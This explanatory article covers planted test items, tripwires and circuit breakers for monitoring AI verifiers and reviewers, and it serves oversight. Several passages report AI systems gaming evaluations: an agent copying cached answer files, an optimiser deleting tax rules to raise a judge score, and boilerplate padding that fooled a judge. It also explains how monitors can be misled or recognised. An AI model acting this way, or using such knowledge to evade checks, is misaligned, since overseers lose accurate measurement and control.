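# Planted Test Items for Monitoring a Verifier: Canaries, Tripwires and Circuit Breakers

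## What planted test items are and why a verifier needs them

A planted test item, or canary, is a piece of work with a known correct verdict that an operator mixes into real work to test the verifier. The verifier, which may be a model, a program or a person, accepts or rejects each item. Its judgment can deteriorate unnoticed because nobody knows the right verdict on most real work. Planted items give the operator a running score of the verifier's accuracy. When that score crosses a threshold, a standing rule called a circuit breaker suspends automatic approval, and people make the decisions until someone has found the fault.

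### A pipeline without an answer key

The problem is easiest to see when one machine does the work and another approves it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most of its commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. To act outside the sandbox it needs permission, which until recently meant interrupting the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a separate model reads each request, considers the user's intent and the security policy, and approves or denies it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and only three requests reached a person. Here the reviewing model is the verifier, and Codex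 is the evaluated system, whose actions the verifier judges. No one has a list of correct verdicts to check the verifier's decisions against.

Intercom, a software company, does this too. Its own account, *AI is approving our pull requests*, describes 497 code changes that Claude wrote and an AI approval system reviewed, approved and shipped over four weeks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular code repositories. Agents alone had reviewed 58.77% of the rest. These figures may miss maintainers who looked at a change without leaving a comment.

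### Why the pass rate is not enough

Such a pipeline produces one measurement without extra work, the pass rate, which is the share of items that the verifier approves. For Codex's reviewer, it was 99.1% on real requests. If the reviewer had broken down and started approving everything, the snapshot would have contained 720 approvals instead of 713, and an operator could have thought that Codex had become more careful.

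A little algebra explains the difficulty. A verifier can make two errors: it can accept a bad item or reject a good one. Let the catch rate *c* be the share of bad items it rejects, the false rejection rate *f* the share of good items it rejects, and *p* the share of bad items in the stream. Then

pass rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

The operator can observe the left-hand side but doesn't know any of the three quantities on the right. The hypothetical verifiers below each check a stream in which 1% of items are bad.

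| Verifier | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 90% | 0.5% | 98.6% |
| Blind to bad items | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Rejecting 1.4% of items at random | 1.4% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Rejecting everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The pass rate rises by less than one percentage point if the verifier starts approving everything, and does not change if it rejects the usual number of items at random. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a verifier that approves everything on this stream is right 99% of the time.

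The pass rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the verifier's skill. Meta's automated code reviewer, RADAR, has examined more than 535,000 changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes its approval rate of 60.31% to a policy decision to relax a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes loops in which one model rewrites an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. The rewriting model had the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

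Operators can instead wait to see whether approved changes cause problems. Adams and colleagues report that engineers revert RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others. This is useful evidence about the pipeline as a whole, but RADAR is designed to handle low-risk changes, so the low revert rate partly reflects how safe those changes already were. Reverts also happen only after a change has done damage and someone has noticed it.

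The operator lacks a set of items with known answers. Trębacz and colleagues built one for testing before deployment. Their reviewer correctly denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile text in a web page or file tries to take over the agent. It denied only 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped on its own, such as by weakening a security setting. The operator could not have learned from the 99.1% approval rate that the reviewer missed nearly one overstep in ten. Such a test measures the verifier only at the time of the test, so planted items are used to keep testing it while it works.

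The same method works on people. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which could reflect safe commands or inattentive users. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so the exact gap may not carry over to ordinary use, but the planted commands did expose a weakness that the approval rate had not shown.

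### Two errors, two kinds of item

An operator uses known-bad items, which the verifier should reject, to measure the catch rate, and known-good items, which it should accept, to measure the false rejection rate. Both kinds are needed because a verifier could pass every known-bad test by rejecting everything, or every known-good test by accepting everything.

Real verifiers come closer to the first extreme than one might expect. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates models that check whether the references in a paper exist. If 2% of references are fake, a checker that flagged every reference would be right in 2% of its flags. At the same rate of fakes, GPT-5.1 was right in 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 references it flagged were genuine. Some more aggressive models detected at least 89% of the fakes, so they would look excellent if tested only on known-bad items. But fewer than 3% of their flags were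 correct, which implies that they rejected more than half of the genuine references.

The literature has no standard names for the two errors. In *HALLMARK*, a false positive is a genuine reference that the checker flags. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares model verifiers on exam questions, the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, or one minus the catch rate. The terms "catch rate" and "false rejection rate" avoid this ambiguity.

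Planted items also differ in difficulty. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a framework in which AI agents extend and test a codebase over many iterations, injects bad inputs alongside real ones in four tiers of increasing deceptiveness. The lowest tier contains errors that any check should catch, and none went undetected in 163 iterations. Such an item can serve as a tripwire item, meaning it is so clear that a single wrong verdict trips the breaker. For subtler items, misses have to be counted, because even a healthy verifier will miss some.

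### Drift and compromise

One of the two broad ways verifiers go wrong is drift, an unintended change in how the verifier judges. A supplier can update a model behind a commercial interface, and Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that it may do so without announcement. In Li's experiments, replacing one Gemini version with another shifted a judge's scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. To an operator watching only the average score, this would have looked like a change in the product. Li's remedy uses the same logic as planted items. If the items and their human labels stay fixed, only a change in the judge can move its scores on them.

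Drift can also start in the software around the model. In an early prototype, Wahi had a model revise the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and one revision replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because human ratings cluster nearer to 3 than to the old judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken judge, and only a human audit caught it. Two planted repositories, one excellent and one dreadful, would have exposed the failure by receiving the same score.

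Compromise is a change in the verifier's verdicts caused by someone or something trying to get certain items passed. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, probes its checking model on each request. It places a fresh random token in the model's context and rejects the input if the model repeats the token or obeys injected instructions. If three probes in a row fail, for example because the model returns errors, the runtime warns that the checking model may have degraded.

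Compromise is harder to detect than drift. Drift has no target, so a reasonably broad set of planted items has a fair chance of registering it, whereas an attacker needs to change the verdict only on the items that matter to the attack. Detecting either one requires planted items that look like real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model defeats a behavioural measurement if it can recognise the probes and behaves differently on them.

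### The loop from planting to resumption

Take a reviewer like the one for Codex. The operating team writes a stock of requests and agrees on the correct verdict for each: a known-bad request might send credentials to a public website, a known-good one might download a routine software package. The team feeds these into the queue in the same form as real requests, and makes sure that an approved known-bad request never runs. (In Anthropic's study only the text on the tester's screen changed, so approval had no effect.)

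A scoring program compares each verdict with the answer key and keeps separate tallies for the two kinds of item. It then compares the tallies with a threshold, which has to allow for chance. A verifier with a steady catch rate of 90% will catch 16 or fewer out of 20 known-bad items about 13% of the time, so a breaker that tripped at 16 would often produce a false trip, which is a trip when the verifier has not changed. The same verifier would almost never catch nine or fewer, so a result that low would suggest that its catch rate had fallen.

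When the tally crosses the threshold, the breaker trips, automatic approval stops, and new requests go to people. Meanwhile, the team re-checks the verdicts given between the last clean result and the trip (a look-back), because the verifier may have been failing before the tally showed it. The team also looks for the cause, which could be a mislabelled planted item. Automatic approval resumes once the team has repaired or cleared the verifier and it again scores well on planted items.

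Published systems tend to include only some of these steps. In *The Kitchen Loop*, when an obviously bad item gets through, the system warns the operator but does not pause anything. Claude Code automatically returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But that rule counts rejections of real work, so it responds to an agent in difficulty, and a classifier that had begun to approve everything would never trigger it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats detection and authority as separate design choices, so although a test item can signal a possible problem, someone must still decide in advance what happens next.

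### Older practices

Clinical laboratories run control samples, which contain known concentrations of the substance being measured, on the same analysers as patient specimens. If a control result falls outside its limits, staff hold back patient results until they find the reason.

Airport security software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it, then reveals that the threat was artificial.

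Forensic laboratories use blind samples, which are mock evidence that a quality manager submits as if it came from a real case. Examiners do not know they are being tested, so the results reflect their everyday work more closely than those of an announced test would.

### Other meanings of the words

"Canary" has several related meanings in computing. In privacy research, it is a unique string hidden in data to detect leakage. Researchers first placed such strings in training data to measure how much a model memorises. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) inserts them into the examples in a model's prompt and tests whether the model's answers reveal their presence. In security, canary files and tokens are decoys that reveal theft, since nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu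 and colleagues, 2026) hides identifiers in documents so that an AI service can recognise a stolen file when someone uploads it. In software engineering, a canary release is a new version that goes to a small share of users before everyone else.

Two other uses are closer to planted items, but they test a system other than the verifier. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) adds simple factual questions to a model's prompts, such as the capital of France, and treats an unusual answer as a sign of hidden behaviour in that model. The other use is to catch a cheating agent. One of the 47 cases in Wahi's contract-review suite mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. The agent still scored 47 out of 47, which revealed that it had been reading cached answer files. In a sandbox without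 those files, it scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose and calls a perfect score a tripwire. A pass on such a case is reason to suspect the agent, whereas a tripwire item gives reason to suspect the verifier when its verdict is wrong.

"Circuit breaker" also has several meanings. Software engineers use it for a component that stops sending requests to a failing service, and the usual names for a breaker's states come from this use. *The Kitchen Loop* applies it to a rule that halts development when ten iterations in a row produce no work. In model safety research, it also means a training method that alters a model's internal representations so that the model breaks off when it starts to generate harmful output. A circuit breaker on a verifier, by contrast, takes away the verifier's power to approve without changing the model itself.

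## Making known-good and known-bad items

Whoever builds planted items has to know the correct verdict on each one without relying on the verifier. The usual sources are past failures, good work with one error added deliberately, real cases that experts have labelled, and items written from scratch to be wrong. These sources differ in how certain the labels are and how closely the items resemble real work, and it is hard to get both certainty and realism.

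### Where the items come from

Past failures make realistic known-bad items, because a verifier has already approved something like them. Wahi gives three examples from a suite in which a model judge and human experts rated the same code from 1 to 5. A backend service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the process. The judge gave its robustness a 4, and the expert gave it a 1. An interface component opened event subscriptions and never closed them; the judge gave it a 4 and the expert a 2. A utility library contained live production credentials and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. All three could go back into a stream as planted items, with names changed and the credentials replaced by fakes. However, such a collection contains only failures that somebody noticed. The team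 has probably also adjusted the verifier with those cases in mind, so catching them now proves less.

To seed an error, the operator takes sound work and changes one thing. The edited version can be labeled bad, provided that the original was sound and the change breaks it. The original can serve as a known-good item, and testing the verifier on both versions is more informative than testing it on either alone. A verifier that rejects both has not found the seeded error, even though its verdict on the bad version is correct.

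Verifiers sometimes reach verdicts for odd reasons. One contract clause in Wahi's suites had a 36-month initial term, which broke the governing rules, and also a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge marked it wrong for missing the semicolon. It therefore helps to record where the seeded error is and compare that with the verifier's stated reason.

Expert-labelled cases come from real work, so they look realistic, but they are expensive. For the code suite, senior engineers scored only 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi concedes that this puts a language model in the position the paper argues against. Such labels are risky for planted items because a verifier built on a similar model may make the same mistakes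 as the labelling model, and their agreement would then look like accuracy.

Known-good items are harder to certify than known-bad ones because certifying them requires ruling out every defect rather than finding one. Work that has been in use for a long time without trouble is a reasonable place to start. Some known-good items should look suspicious at first sight, as legitimate work sometimes does. If they are all obviously harmless, the measured false rejection rate will be lower than the real one.

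### How certain the label must be

An operator who only counts results can live with a few wrong labels. Suppose that a share *e* of the supposedly known-bad items are in fact good. With a catch rate *c* and a false rejection rate *f*, the operator will measure

(1 − *e*)*c* + *ef*.

If a verifier has a 90% catch rate and a 0.5% false rejection rate, and 5% of the items labeled bad are actually good, its measured catch rate will be 85.5%. This error stays about the same as long as the items do, so a real decline still shows. But if the operator swaps in a new batch with more wrong labels, the verifier will appear to have got worse.

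A tripwire item has no such tolerance for wrong labels. Suppose one label in 100 is wrong, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the verifier has broken by the time a new tripwire item first runs. If the verdict on that item disagrees with the label, the label is about ten times as likely to be wrong as the verifier. A single verdict can therefore justify stopping anything only if label errors are much rarer than verifier failures, which means that a more reliable verifier requires more accurate labels.

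Operators can remove most of these errors by running each new tripwire item for a probation period without connecting it to the breaker. A healthy verifier will contradict a wrong label almost at once, and people can find out why before the item can trip the breaker. It also helps if two people, working separately and seeing only the item, reach the same verdict.

This filter is suitable only for tripwire items. If an operator also discarded every subtle item that the current verifier got wrong, the set would favor the verifier's strengths, and the catch rate would be near 100% because of how the items were selected.

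A correct human judgment can still be recorded as the wrong label. Wahi's team used a program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching the metadata for a particular string. When the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It labelled one agreement compliant although the mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked this as an error, and the model optimising the agent's instructions deleted the tax rules to improve the score.

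A team that trusts a bad label can do the same thing by hand and "repair" a verifier that was working. After a tripwire item fails, someone should read the item and its stored label before anyone changes the verifier.

### Testing that a verifier is running

The EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, has been a standard known-bad item for antivirus software since the early 1990s. It is a string of 68 printable characters, short enough to read out over the telephone. The file is harmless and, when run, only prints a line identifying itself, but most scanners treat it as a virus because their makers agreed to do so. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

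Detecting the test file shows that a scanner is installed and "awake", but does not prove that it detects any real virus, according to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from an industry standards body. To identify the file, a scanner has to check only that it begins with the 68 characters, is no longer than 128 characters, and has nothing but blank space after the string. To find real malware, scanners rely heavily on other methods, such as running a suspicious program in isolation and watching its behaviour. A scanner could still detect the test file if all of those methods stopped working.

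SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, by default gives a score of 1,000 to any message containing a certain 68-byte string, which is high enough for any installation to flag the message as spam. The filter would still flag that message even if it had become far too lenient with ordinary spam.

Such a test is still useful. The EICAR file lets users see what warning appears and whether the administrator receives a notice. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive and inside a zip within a zip, so users can check how many layers their scanner opens. The operator of a model verifier can similarly submit one obvious error in every form in which real work arrives, such as a long document, an attachment or a request in another language. If the item comes back rejected, work in that form is reaching the verifier and the rejection is having an effect.

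Sensitivity, a different property, is how small or well hidden an error can be before the verifier starts to miss it. Only items near the limit of the verifier's ability can measure it. AMTSO wrote its guide because testers kept confusing the two properties and using the EICAR file to compare products. Some testers had earlier used Rosenthal's Virus Simulator, which mostly produced harmless imitations of viruses. AMTSO recounts that this forced antivirus makers to add detection for the imitations to avoid losing marks, which improved scores without making anyone safer.

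Attackers can also copy a public test item. The worm Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR string, and when it first appeared, many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus makers tightened the test file's definition to limit what may follow the string. Any marker that lets software treat an item as "only a test" carries this risk.

### Four tiers of bad signals

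*The Kitchen Loop* gives the most detailed public record of planted items in a working AI pipeline, including tests of both running and sensitivity. The pipeline belongs to Edge, a platform that reports events and opportunities in decentralised finance. More than 46 software agents scan market data and other sources and produce "signals", such as a claim that lending rates on two services now differ enough to exploit.

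The verifier here is a quality gate that tests each signal's format, compares its facts with outside data sources, looks for stale or duplicate reports, and has three language models assess the reasoning. The system injects 21 bad signals, in four tiers, alongside the real ones.

| Tier | Examples | Items | Expected catch rate | At iteration 1 | At iteration 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously bad | A yield of 999,999%; a signal with an empty title and description | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
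| Shadow | A real event that is already over; a trend that is weeks old | 5 | 50–80% | 33% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Accurate data with a wrong conclusion; a correct method applied to the wrong period | 5 | 30–60% | 67% | 100% |
| Mixed true and false | Three true claims and two invented ones; a real event at the wrong company or service | 5 | 20–50% | Added around iteration 100 | 100% |

Three further items simulate problems with an outside data source: one times out, one returns an error, and one returns only half the expected fields. In each case the gate should mark the signal as unverifiable rather than accept or reject it, and it did so for all three. Other pipelines could use these items too, because a verifier that loses access to its evidence may approve by default.

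No obviously bad item ever got past the gate. If all six ran every time, the gate gave 978 correct verdicts, but all on the same six items. A fixed format check that catches an empty title once will catch it every time. The long record therefore mainly shows that the gate stayed switched on, much as the EICAR file would. A miss would only have produced a warning to the operator, and since the gate never missed one of these items, they never tested the warning.

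The gate's catch rate on the shadow items stayed at 33% for more than 70 iterations. The first attempted repair relied on the panel of three models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), which caught zero to two of the items per iteration and did not improve. An item with such unstable results can contribute to a count but cannot serve as a tripwire.

Yannick Roy, the paper's author, credits the lasting repair to deterministic rules, which always give the same verdict on the same input. The rules, with names such as STALE_NARRATIVES and STALE_CATALYSTS, encode the patterns behind the misses. The catch rate then rose to 100% and stayed there. Roy lists this repair among those the automated development loop made itself, and concludes that fixed rules are better than model judgment for safety-critical gates. That is plausible for stale news, because a program can compare two dates more reliably than a language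 model can, but less obvious for a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate data.

The details of the repair are uncertain. One passage places it before iteration 88 and others at iteration 124. An appendix attributes the improvement to additional fact-checking programs and does not mention the rules. A single run of five items cannot produce catch rates of 33% or 67%, so the early sets were probably a different size, or the figures pool several runs. The pattern of a long plateau followed by a perfect score is consistent, but readers cannot tell how many items the early figures were based on or which change caused the improvement.

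### What a catch rate of 100% can hide

All three harder tiers finished above the range Roy had expected. He had expected the gate to catch at most half of the mixed items, and it caught all of them. The gate may really have become that good, or the repairs may have fitted only the planted items.

A rule called STALE_NARRATIVES might compare the date of an event with the date of the signal, which would catch stale stories that nobody had thought of when writing the rule. It might instead be a list of old stories that happens to include those in the planted items. Either version would score 100% on the shadow tier, but only the date comparison would improve the gate's performance on real signals.

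For such cases, Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. In the same paper, Wahi's team tuned a judge's instructions on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched the reference labels on 80% of them, but the match was only 51.9% on all 54 directories. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, which leaves 16 matches on the 39 directories outside the tuning set, or 41%. The labels may explain part of the drop, since a model supplied those that the engineers did not, but the drop is too large to ignore.

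The remedy is to set some items aside before any repair begins. In Wahi's largest suite, 81 of 100 cases were available for improving the agent's instructions. The components that proposed changes never saw the other 19, and the team took only an overall pass rate from them. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 and by 10.5 points on the 19. A real improvement should produce similar gains on both sets, though 19 cases is a small sample.

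Roy reports no comparable test on withheld items, though another result in the paper makes one desirable. At the first iteration, between 76% and 85% of signals passed the checks on format, facts and timing. By iteration 163, all of them did. Those checks were then accepting every real signal while the gate as a whole was rejecting every planted one. The agents may have stopped producing bad signals, especially as the team had excluded 18 faulty agents, but a gate fitted to its own test items would give the same result. To find out which explanation is right, the operator could have people label a sample of accepted real signals and ask someone who has not read the rules to write new shadow items.

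### Impossible items

An impossible item is one whose "correct" answer no honest work would produce. Wahi's accidental full-stop case is an example, and it exposed an agent that was reading cached answers.

The agent cheated by listing the files in its working directory, finding saved results from earlier runs and copying out the expected text. Runs of this kind scored 100% on six suites, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A perfect score alone could have come from an excellent agent, but skill was a much less plausible explanation for passing the impossible item. That pass would have been equally strong evidence if the answers had leaked by a route nobody had thought of. A scoring program that marks everything correct will also pass the impossible item, so the operator has to inspect the scorer as well as look for a leak.

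Wahi's companion paper relies on the same incident, so it adds no independent evidence. In it, Wahi warns against treating a pass on an impossible item as proof of deliberate cheating, because coincidence, an ambiguous item or an unrelated bug could also cause one. An agent that cheats selectively could also fail the item on purpose. Wahi recommends measuring how often impossible items detect real leaks and how often they raise false alarms, and excluding them from the ordinary quality score, where they would penalise honest work.

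Wahi's alarm goes off when a suite reaches a perfect score. Watching the impossible item directly would be safer, because an agent that copied 46 of 47 answers, including the impossible one, would not set off the alarm even though its answer to that item would show that it had copied.

The idea needs some adjustment for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. An operator could mark a sound piece of work as bad in the answer key and see whether the verifier rejects it. But an honest verifier with a false rejection rate of 0.5% would also reject it once in 200 attempts. Matching several false entries would be stronger evidence. So would giving a specific, absurd reason that matched one in the key, because there are far more possible reasons than verdicts.

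In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested its human reviewers for language model use. Some reviewers had agreed not to use the models, either by choosing that rule or by saying they would accept it. In the PDF of every submitted paper, the organisers hid an instruction, readable by a model but invisible to a person, to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

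*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this method identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. A person checked each review. The conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of those reviewers. The other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of a paper of their own, though the first version of the announcement wrongly linked the rejected papers to all 506. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had broken the rule.

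Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review by a reviewer under the ban at 0.0001, which makes these labels more certain than most that depend on expert opinion. They could calculate the probability because the phrases were chosen at random. Whatever the reviewer's style, an honest review is extremely unlikely to contain the exact pair of phrases assigned to the paper.

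A review that the method did not flag may still have been written by a model. Reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. In the organisers' own experiments, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum. The method also shows how a reviewer worked but not whether the verdict was right, and the organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews. One advantage over separate planted items is that nobody had to write or review a fake paper.

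### When test material reacts differently from real work

Planted items can mislead even when all the labels are correct and nobody is cheating, because the verifier may respond to them differently from real items. Clinical laboratories call a control sample non-commutable when it has this problem. Control samples, which laboratories run alongside patient specimens, often start as pooled human or animal serum that the manufacturer may freeze-dry, stabilise or enrich with the substance being measured. This treatment also changes the rest of the sample, which can affect the test's chemistry. When a laboratory starts a new batch of reagent, the control result may then shift while patient results do not, or the reverse.

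Planted items are made differently from real work, and the difference can affect how they look to a verifier. People who write a bad item from scratch tend to give it one clear fault and all the context needed to find it, whereas real bad work is often untidy, incomplete and wrong in several ways at once. Items written by a language model have other peculiarities. Wahi cites earlier research in which model judges favoured text from their own model, so a known-good item written by the verifier's own model may pass too easily.

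Suppose a verifier catches 90% of bad items, planted or real, and after an update still catches 90% of the planted ones but only 75% of the real ones. The operator's chart will not show the drop, because it tracks only planted items. If the catch rate instead falls only on planted items, the breaker trips even though the verifier is still catching real bad items at the same rate. Either can happen without the verifier recognizing that an item is a test, which is a separate problem.

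Laboratories guard against this by measuring patient specimens with both the old and the new reagent. Operators can do the same with a sample of real items on which experts have settled the verdict. They run this sample and the planted items through two versions of the verifier and compare how the results change. If the catch rate falls by ten points on the real bad items and by about ten on the planted ones, the planted items are a fair substitute, but not if it falls on only one of the two groups.

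The comparison takes a lot of labelling where bad work is rare, because the operator has to label many good items to find enough real bad ones. A collection of past failures helps with this. The operator also has to repeat the comparison after any major change of model, because an item that was a good stand-in for real work with one verifier may be a poor one with the next.

### Refreshing and retiring items

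The EICAR test file has kept the same 68 characters for decades. When EICAR revised its documentation in 2006, it left the file unchanged so that existing software would still recognise it. A permanent, public item is ideal for testing whether a verifier is running. Items that measure sensitivity, however, become less useful over time, and the cases above suggest when to replace them.

The clearest reason to retire an item is that someone has used it to repair the verifier. Once a rule, prompt or training example is based on the item, the verifier's catching it shows only that the repair is still in place. The item can still be used to check the repair, but it should no longer count towards the catch rate. Its replacement should contain the same type of error in different material, and ideally come from someone who has not seen the repair. Seeded errors are convenient for making replacements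 because the same fault can be put into any number of sound originals.

Exposure is another reason. Wahi's agent found its answers in saved result files, and planted items can also leak through logs, shared prompts, published examples or data that a supplier later uses for training. An operator who suspects a leak should assume it affects every item stored in the same place.

A label can also become wrong even though the item hasn't changed. One of Edge's shadow items is an opportunity that has dropped below the reporting threshold since an agent detected it. If the market recovers, the "bad" signal becomes a good one. A new company policy can likewise make the label on a code change or contract clause wrong. Items that depend on dates, prices or rules need a review date, and a tripwire item is best built on something that will not change, such as a percentage that is impossible under any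 market conditions.

An item that the verifier has caught every time for months provides little information. It may make a good tripwire item, but the operator will need harder items to see a gradual decline. A miss is no reason to retire an item unless its label turns out to be wrong, because dropping the items that a verifier fails would raise its catch rate without improving the verifier.

For each item, the operator should record where it came from, who labelled it and why, which error the verifier is supposed to find, and who has seen the answer.

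Replacing planted items works best in stages. If the whole set changes at once and the catch rate drops from 90% to 80%, the operator can't tell whether the verifier has got worse or the new items are harder. Laboratories switching to a new batch of control material run it alongside the old one for a time, and operators can do the same with planted items. If the verifier catches 90% of the old items and 80% of the new ones during the same week, the difference comes from the items, and the operator can adjust the expected rate before retiring the old ones. The anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items used to compare the verifier's current and past performance, has to stay out of this rotation.

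## Putting the items into the live stream

A planted item has to reach the verifier in the same way as real work, and the operator has to find and remove it afterwards. Airports have done both for more than twenty years with threat image projection, software that adds artificial threats to X-ray images of bags. Research on airport screening has found that planting bad items can change how well people find real ones.

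### How threat image projection works

At a security checkpoint, the verifier is the screener, the officer who reads the X-ray images. The software picks a bag at random and merges its X-ray image with that of a prohibited item, chosen at random from a library. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the usual rate at 1–4% of bags.

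*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport projected fictional threats onto the images of 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the system was monitoring them. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examined the image again without the fictional threat. Otherwise, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosive.

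The second look is necessary because the first verdict was about the fictional threat, and the passenger's own belongings still need a verdict. Without it, a real weapon could pass in the same bag as a projected one. Similarly, when an operator seeds an error into a real code change, the original change still needs its own review.

Screeners are also told when they miss a projected threat. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe a message that appears if the screener has not reacted within a set time. A different message appears if the screener raises an alarm on a bag without a projection.

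The scanner manufacturer Rapiscan Systems lets a supervisor change how often threats appear, how long the screener has for an initial and a secondary decision, what share of projections each category of threat receives, and which images the library contains. These settings affect the score. A shorter time limit turns slow detections into misses. At the European airport, at least 60% of the library images were bombs, so the overall score mostly measured how well screeners found bombs. When testers smuggled real items through that airport's checkpoints, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun. If a supervisor projected more knives and fewer guns, scores would probably fall even if the screeners were as good as before.

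Rapiscan's reports also include a "false alarm rate", based on alarms where the system had projected nothing. The name is misleading because, as Buser and colleagues point out, many of these alarms are correct, for example when a passenger has packed too much liquid. Ordinary projection therefore measures only the catch rate. Some systems instead show prepared images of whole bags, so the airport can include bags it knows to be harmless and measure the false rejection rate as well.

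### When and where an item enters

The simplest way to time planted items is to plant one after each real item with a fixed probability, say 2%. The time since the last planted item then doesn't help predict when the next will come. If the operator planted every fiftieth item instead, a person or a model that remembers earlier items could learn the pattern.

Random timing leaves gaps. At a planting rate of 2%, any given run of 200 real items has about a 2% chance of containing no planted item. The operator can insert a planted item after a long gap, but its timing will be easier to predict.

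Planting by count also puts more items into busy periods, when some faults are most likely. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners' detection rate declined over a session only when they had many images to judge per minute. An operator who tested them only at quiet times would have missed the decline.

Planted items should enter where real work enters, pass through the same software and carry the same kind of details, such as an author, a timestamp and a reference number in the normal sequence. Suppose a file converter drops every table before documents reach a model verifier. If the operator skips the converter and gives the model the planted document as finished text, the table is still there, and the model catches the error in it. The same error in a real document never reaches the model, yet the measured catch rate stays high.

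A planted item can test only the steps that come after it enters the stream. Threat image projection adds a picture of a threat after the machine has X-rayed the bag, so a screener's good score is no evidence that the machine produces clear pictures of real objects.

### The ledger

If a planted item looks like real work, the operator needs a separate record of which items are planted. This ledger holds each item's reference number, correct verdict and time of insertion. The scoring program adds the verifier's verdict, the version of the verifier that gave it, and confirmation that the item has left the stream.

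Neither the verifier nor the evaluated system should be able to read the ledger, since either could copy the answers, as Wahi's contract-review agent did. Having no lasting ledger is worse, because if the list of planted items exists only in a running program's memory, a restart leaves known-bad items in the queue with nothing to distinguish them from real ones.

The program should write the ledger entry before it inserts the item. A crash between the two steps then leaves an entry without an item, which does no harm, whereas the reverse order could leave an unrecorded bad item in the stream. The ledger should also store a fingerprint of the content, because a system may give an item a new number when someone copies or resubmits it.

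The planting channel needs protection because anyone who controls it can change what the verifier sees and what the operator believes about the verifier.

### Taking the items out again

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like an explosive on her screen, but it was a projected test image. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software normally flashes the words "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it did not. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, the screener pressed the button that should have identified a test, got no response and told her supervisor. Staff searched the bags on the belt for the nonexistent device, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. By the time they reopened, no plane had left for more than an hour, and arrivals were at least 90 minutes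 late.

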